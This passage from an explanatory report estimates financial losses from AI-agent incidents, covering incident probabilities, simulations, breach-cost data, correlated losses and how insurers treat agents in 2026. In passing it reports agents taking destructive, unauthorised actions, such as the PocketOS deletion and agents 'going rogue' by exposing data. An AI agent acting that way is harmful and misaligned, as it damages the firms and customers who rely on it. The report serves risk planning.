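One in ten is close to a published estimate for security incidents of all kinds. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) put a typical firm's chance of at least one significant incident in the next year at 9.3 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because Cyentia chose a cautious method that counted only organisations already in its incident database. Nobody has a comparable figure for agents.

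An agent's workload also affects how often incidents occur. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use h for the chance that any one consequential action does harm. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in k actions is 1 − (1 − h)^k. If h is 1 in 10,000, an agent that takes 1,000 consequential actions a year has a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one incident that year, and one that takes 2,000 has an 18 per cent chance.

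Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm. In their simulation, reviewing an agent's actions still left a catastrophic action unblocked in about 6.6 of every 10,000 sessions. At that rate, a business running a million sessions a year would have about 660 catastrophes. Their formal proof is less persuasive, because it assumes that review cannot stop the irreversible action. But the simulated rate alone is a good reason to remove any permission for irreversible actions that the agent doesn't need.

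### Ranges and simulation

The time to stop varies from one incident to the next, and using a single value can put the controls in the wrong order. Suppose the invented company stops half of all copying incidents in ten minutes, 30 per cent in two hours and 20 per cent in eight hours:

| Control | Loss at ten minutes | Loss at two hours | Loss at eight hours | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
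| None | $210,000 | $870,000 | $1,150,000 | $596,000 |
| Every stop twice as fast | $180,000 | $510,000 | $1,150,000 | $473,000 |
| Segmentation | $210,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $230,000 |
| Rate limit | $153,500 | $186,500 | $294,500 | $191,600 |

The rate limit now reduces the loss more than segmentation does, because most incidents end well before eight hours. Stopping the agent twice as fast also becomes worthwhile, though it still doesn't reduce the loss in the slowest cases. Putting the average time to stop, 137 minutes, into the formula would have given a loss of $972,000 without controls, whereas the true average is $596,000. The formula gives too high a figure when used this way because the loss stops growing once the agent has taken every record.

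Three possible times fit in a table, but a company will usually be unsure about speed, cost and frequency as well. Monte Carlo simulation handles them together by drawing random values from a range for each:

1. Draw the number of incidents in one imaginary year.
2. For each incident, draw a speed, a time to stop and the costs, and calculate the loss.
3. Add up the losses for the year.
4. Repeat this for 10,000 years.
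5. Work out the share of years in which the loss exceeded each amount.

The last step gives a loss exceedance curve. In the example above, with one incident every ten years, the loss would exceed $500,000 in about 5 per cent of years without controls, and in no years with either segmentation or the rate limit. The company can rerun the simulation for each control it is considering.

The company can take some ranges from its own logs and drills. Where it has no records, as with the frequency of agent incidents, it can ask several experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) fits a range to each expert's uncertainty and carries all the ranges through the simulation, so the result shows how uncertain the experts are, which a single number would hide.

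Drawing each value separately can badly understate the loss, because bad values often come together. An attacker who takes over a powerful agent may also delay detection and prevent recovery. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of a customer-service agent, with an attack in 3 per cent of them. Each attack made harmful actions more likely, recovery less likely and the blast radius larger. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 a session, but the average across the simulated sessions was $1,775. Attacks accounted for 98 per cent of the worst 1 per cent of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee chose all the inputs for illustration, so we can infer little about real agents from the size of the gap, but if bad values also come together in real agents, multiplying separate averages would understate the loss there too.

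### What security incidents have cost

Cyentia found a median loss of $603,000 and a mean of $14 million across publicly reported security incidents from 2015 to 2024. Five per cent of losses exceeded $32 million. The mean is 23 times the median, so a company's plans will depend heavily on which figure it uses.

Analysts often describe such losses with a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Fitting one to Cyentia's median and 95th percentile gives a mean of about $11 million. On this curve, the costliest 5 per cent of incidents account for about 78 per cent of all losses, and about one incident in nine costs more than the mean. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) uses the same kind of fit for simulations but warns that the fit understates the extreme tail. Cyentia's data seem to support this, since the actual mean was about $3 million higher than the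 fitted mean.

This pattern favours controls that limit the largest losses. Halving the cost of every incident below the 95th percentile would reduce total losses on the fitted curve by only about 11 per cent. Segmentation reduces the average loss by more than its effect on a typical incident suggests, because it still limits damage when other controls have failed.

The insurance claims Verizon analysed follow the same pattern, but the losses are smaller. Half of the claims that led to a payment involved losses above $83,000, 10 per cent above $920,000 and 2.5 per cent above $5 million. Verizon chose not to publish the average but wrote that it was in seven figures, so it must exceed the loss in about nine out of ten claims. Verizon left out claims too small for the insurer to pay, which raises the median, and counted only costs that the policies covered, which lowers it.

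The best-known estimate of the average cost of a breach is $4.99 million, from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), which covers breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. That is a record, and 12 per cent more than the year before. The average in the United States was $11.5 million, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The $4.99 million is an average across only organisations that had a breach, so it is neither a typical loss nor what an organisation should expect to lose in a year.

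IBM also found that breaches cost $4.32 million on average when organisations identified and contained them within 200 days, and $5.65 million when they took longer. That difference does little to help estimate the cost of bulk copying, because an agent could finish copying within hours.

Loss estimates depend heavily on the source of the data. Cyentia's recorded losses for 2024 have a median of $950,000, while a separate sample from news coverage of the same year has a median of $28.5 million, presumably because journalists mostly report very large losses. On Cyentia's trend line, the 2024 median is $2.9 million. A company that took its estimate from the news could plan for a loss 30 times too large.

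The kind of incident matters just as much. Cyentia's trend puts the median loss from accidental disclosure and insider misuse at $6,900 in 2024, compared with $3.2 million for ransomware. Ponemon's average of $747,107 for a negligent insider incident is more than 100 times that $6,900 median, partly because it is a mean and includes more kinds of cost. If agents' mistakes resemble those of careless employees, most will cost little. But Cyentia's trend puts the 90th percentile for accidental disclosure and insider misuse at $1.6 million, so a company could not safely plan on the median.

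### When many organisations lose at once

Losses are correlated when one cause produces many of them, as the theft of Drift's tokens did at Salesloft's customers. Correlation between companies' losses matters to an insurer that covers them all, though it doesn't change any one company's average loss. Correlation also matters within a company that runs hundreds of agents on one model or connector.

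Nagaraj and Lee compared the reserve needed per agent to cover losses 99 per cent of the time. For a single agent, the reserve was $2,245. In a group of 256 independent agents, it fell to $153 each, because when one agent had a bad result, the rest usually had ordinary ones. When all 256 shared a model, it rose to $782 each, about five times as much. The inputs are again illustrative.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways losses could be correlated. Three model providers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, and three cloud companies supply about 60 per cent of the computing that agents run on. A fault in a widely used application could also affect all its customers, and a single court ruling could make many companies liable for the same conduct. The danger is reduced because each provider offers several families of models with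 different weaknesses, and many developers keep another provider's model in reserve. Attacks that could affect nearly all agents have so far appeared only as demonstrations and have not caused a major loss.

An earlier edition of Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined the 50 largest incidents that affected several organisations. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of them, and those 34 accounted for 99 per cent of the recorded losses. In Verizon's data, software supply-chain incidents made up only 2 per cent of claims, but their median loss was $252,666 and the costliest 2.5 per cent exceeded $100 million. The largest figures are the limits of the victims' insurance policies, so actual losses may have been higher.

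A company can reduce its share of such a loss by giving each connector access to fewer records. Buying agents from two suppliers helps less if the agents run on the same model.

### How insurers treat agents in 2026

Insurance can pay for a loss that controls fail to prevent, but many policies predate agents and don't mention them, which insurers call "silent" cover. A claim may then depend on what counts as a cyber incident. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report from August, says most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as unauthorised access. An agent that exposes data through access its employer gave it may involve no such event. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) raises the same question, which might also have arisen after the deletion at PocketOS, since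 no attacker was involved.

Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policy wording rather than excluding AI. QBE told Reuters that losses remain covered when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Some insurers are discussing exclusions for failures that affect many customers at once. Some may also conclude that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event, which could rule out cover for many of the cases that have no attacker.

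In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion to general liability cover for injury and damage arising from generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed.

Companies can also buy policies written specifically for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that some insurers specialise in models whose performance declines and others in false output or deepfakes. The study relies largely on what insurers advertise, and their actual policies may cover less. Leung and colleagues consider the failure of a widely used model the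 one genuinely new problem for insurers, because many customers could claim at once.

Insurers have few past claims from which to set a price, so they ask about controls. Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* says they look at how much access agents have, what has to happen before an agent can take a high-impact action, and whether staff can detect abnormal behaviour. Trout and colleagues add rate limits, access settings and records of how often people override the agent. Several of these researchers, including Trout, work for a company that insures AI and sets a standard for agents, so they have a commercial interest in this kind of assessment. The insurers' questions cover much the same quantities as the loss formula, so a company that has measured those quantities should find an insurer's questionnaire easier to answer.

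Insurance can also weaken the case for controls. Suppose the invented company has a policy that pays up to $1 million after the company has paid the first $100,000. The company would then pay $150,000 of the $1.15 million loss without controls, or $100,000 with all three in place. The controls prevent almost $1 million of damage, but the company saves only $50,000 per incident unless the insurer lowers the premium.

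### Are these estimates false precision?

Every input to the $153,500 estimate was invented, so its precision is misleading. Real inputs would be better but still poor, because nobody knows how often agents cause incidents, published median losses differ by a factor of hundreds, and the mean loss depends on rare disasters that a company may never have experienced. Cyentia also found that losses do not rise in proportion to the number of records, so assuming a constant $5 a record is wrong.

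The usual reply is that the estimates are meant to rank controls, not predict losses, and ranking takes much less information. If two controls leave the frequency of incidents unchanged, that frequency multiplies both losses equally and the fixed cost adds the same amount to both, so neither affects the order. With a single set of values for speed and time to stop, the cost per record doesn't affect the order either, provided that losing more records always costs more. Suppose the cost rose with the square root of the number of records, with 200,000 still costing $1 million. The loss would then be about $395,000 with the ten-minute stop, $466,000 with segmentation and $530,000 with the rate limit. These amounts are nearly double the earlier ones, but the order is the same.

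The ranking therefore depends mainly on reach, speed and time to stop, all of which a company can measure in its own systems. That answers the objection well, but companies also use these estimates for decisions that need more than a ranking. To choose between segmentation and a model that causes fewer incidents, a company needs at least a rough estimate of how many fewer. To decide whether a control is worth its price, or how much insurance to buy, it needs loss estimates in dollars. A range such as $100,000 to $2 million reflects the uncertainty in those estimates better than a single figure, even if it leaves the decision open.

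The ranking of the controls can also change with the inputs, as it did with the time to stop the agent, so the company should repeat the calculation at both ends of each input's range. If segmentation comes first in nearly every case, the company need not wait for a more exact loss estimate before adopting it. If the order keeps changing, the company should measure the input responsible before spending much. A drill could measure the time to stop in a day.

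The formula also includes only the company's own costs. A customer whose medical details leak may suffer for years, while the company pays $5 to send a letter. A company that compares controls only by its own losses will therefore tend to protect its customers too little.
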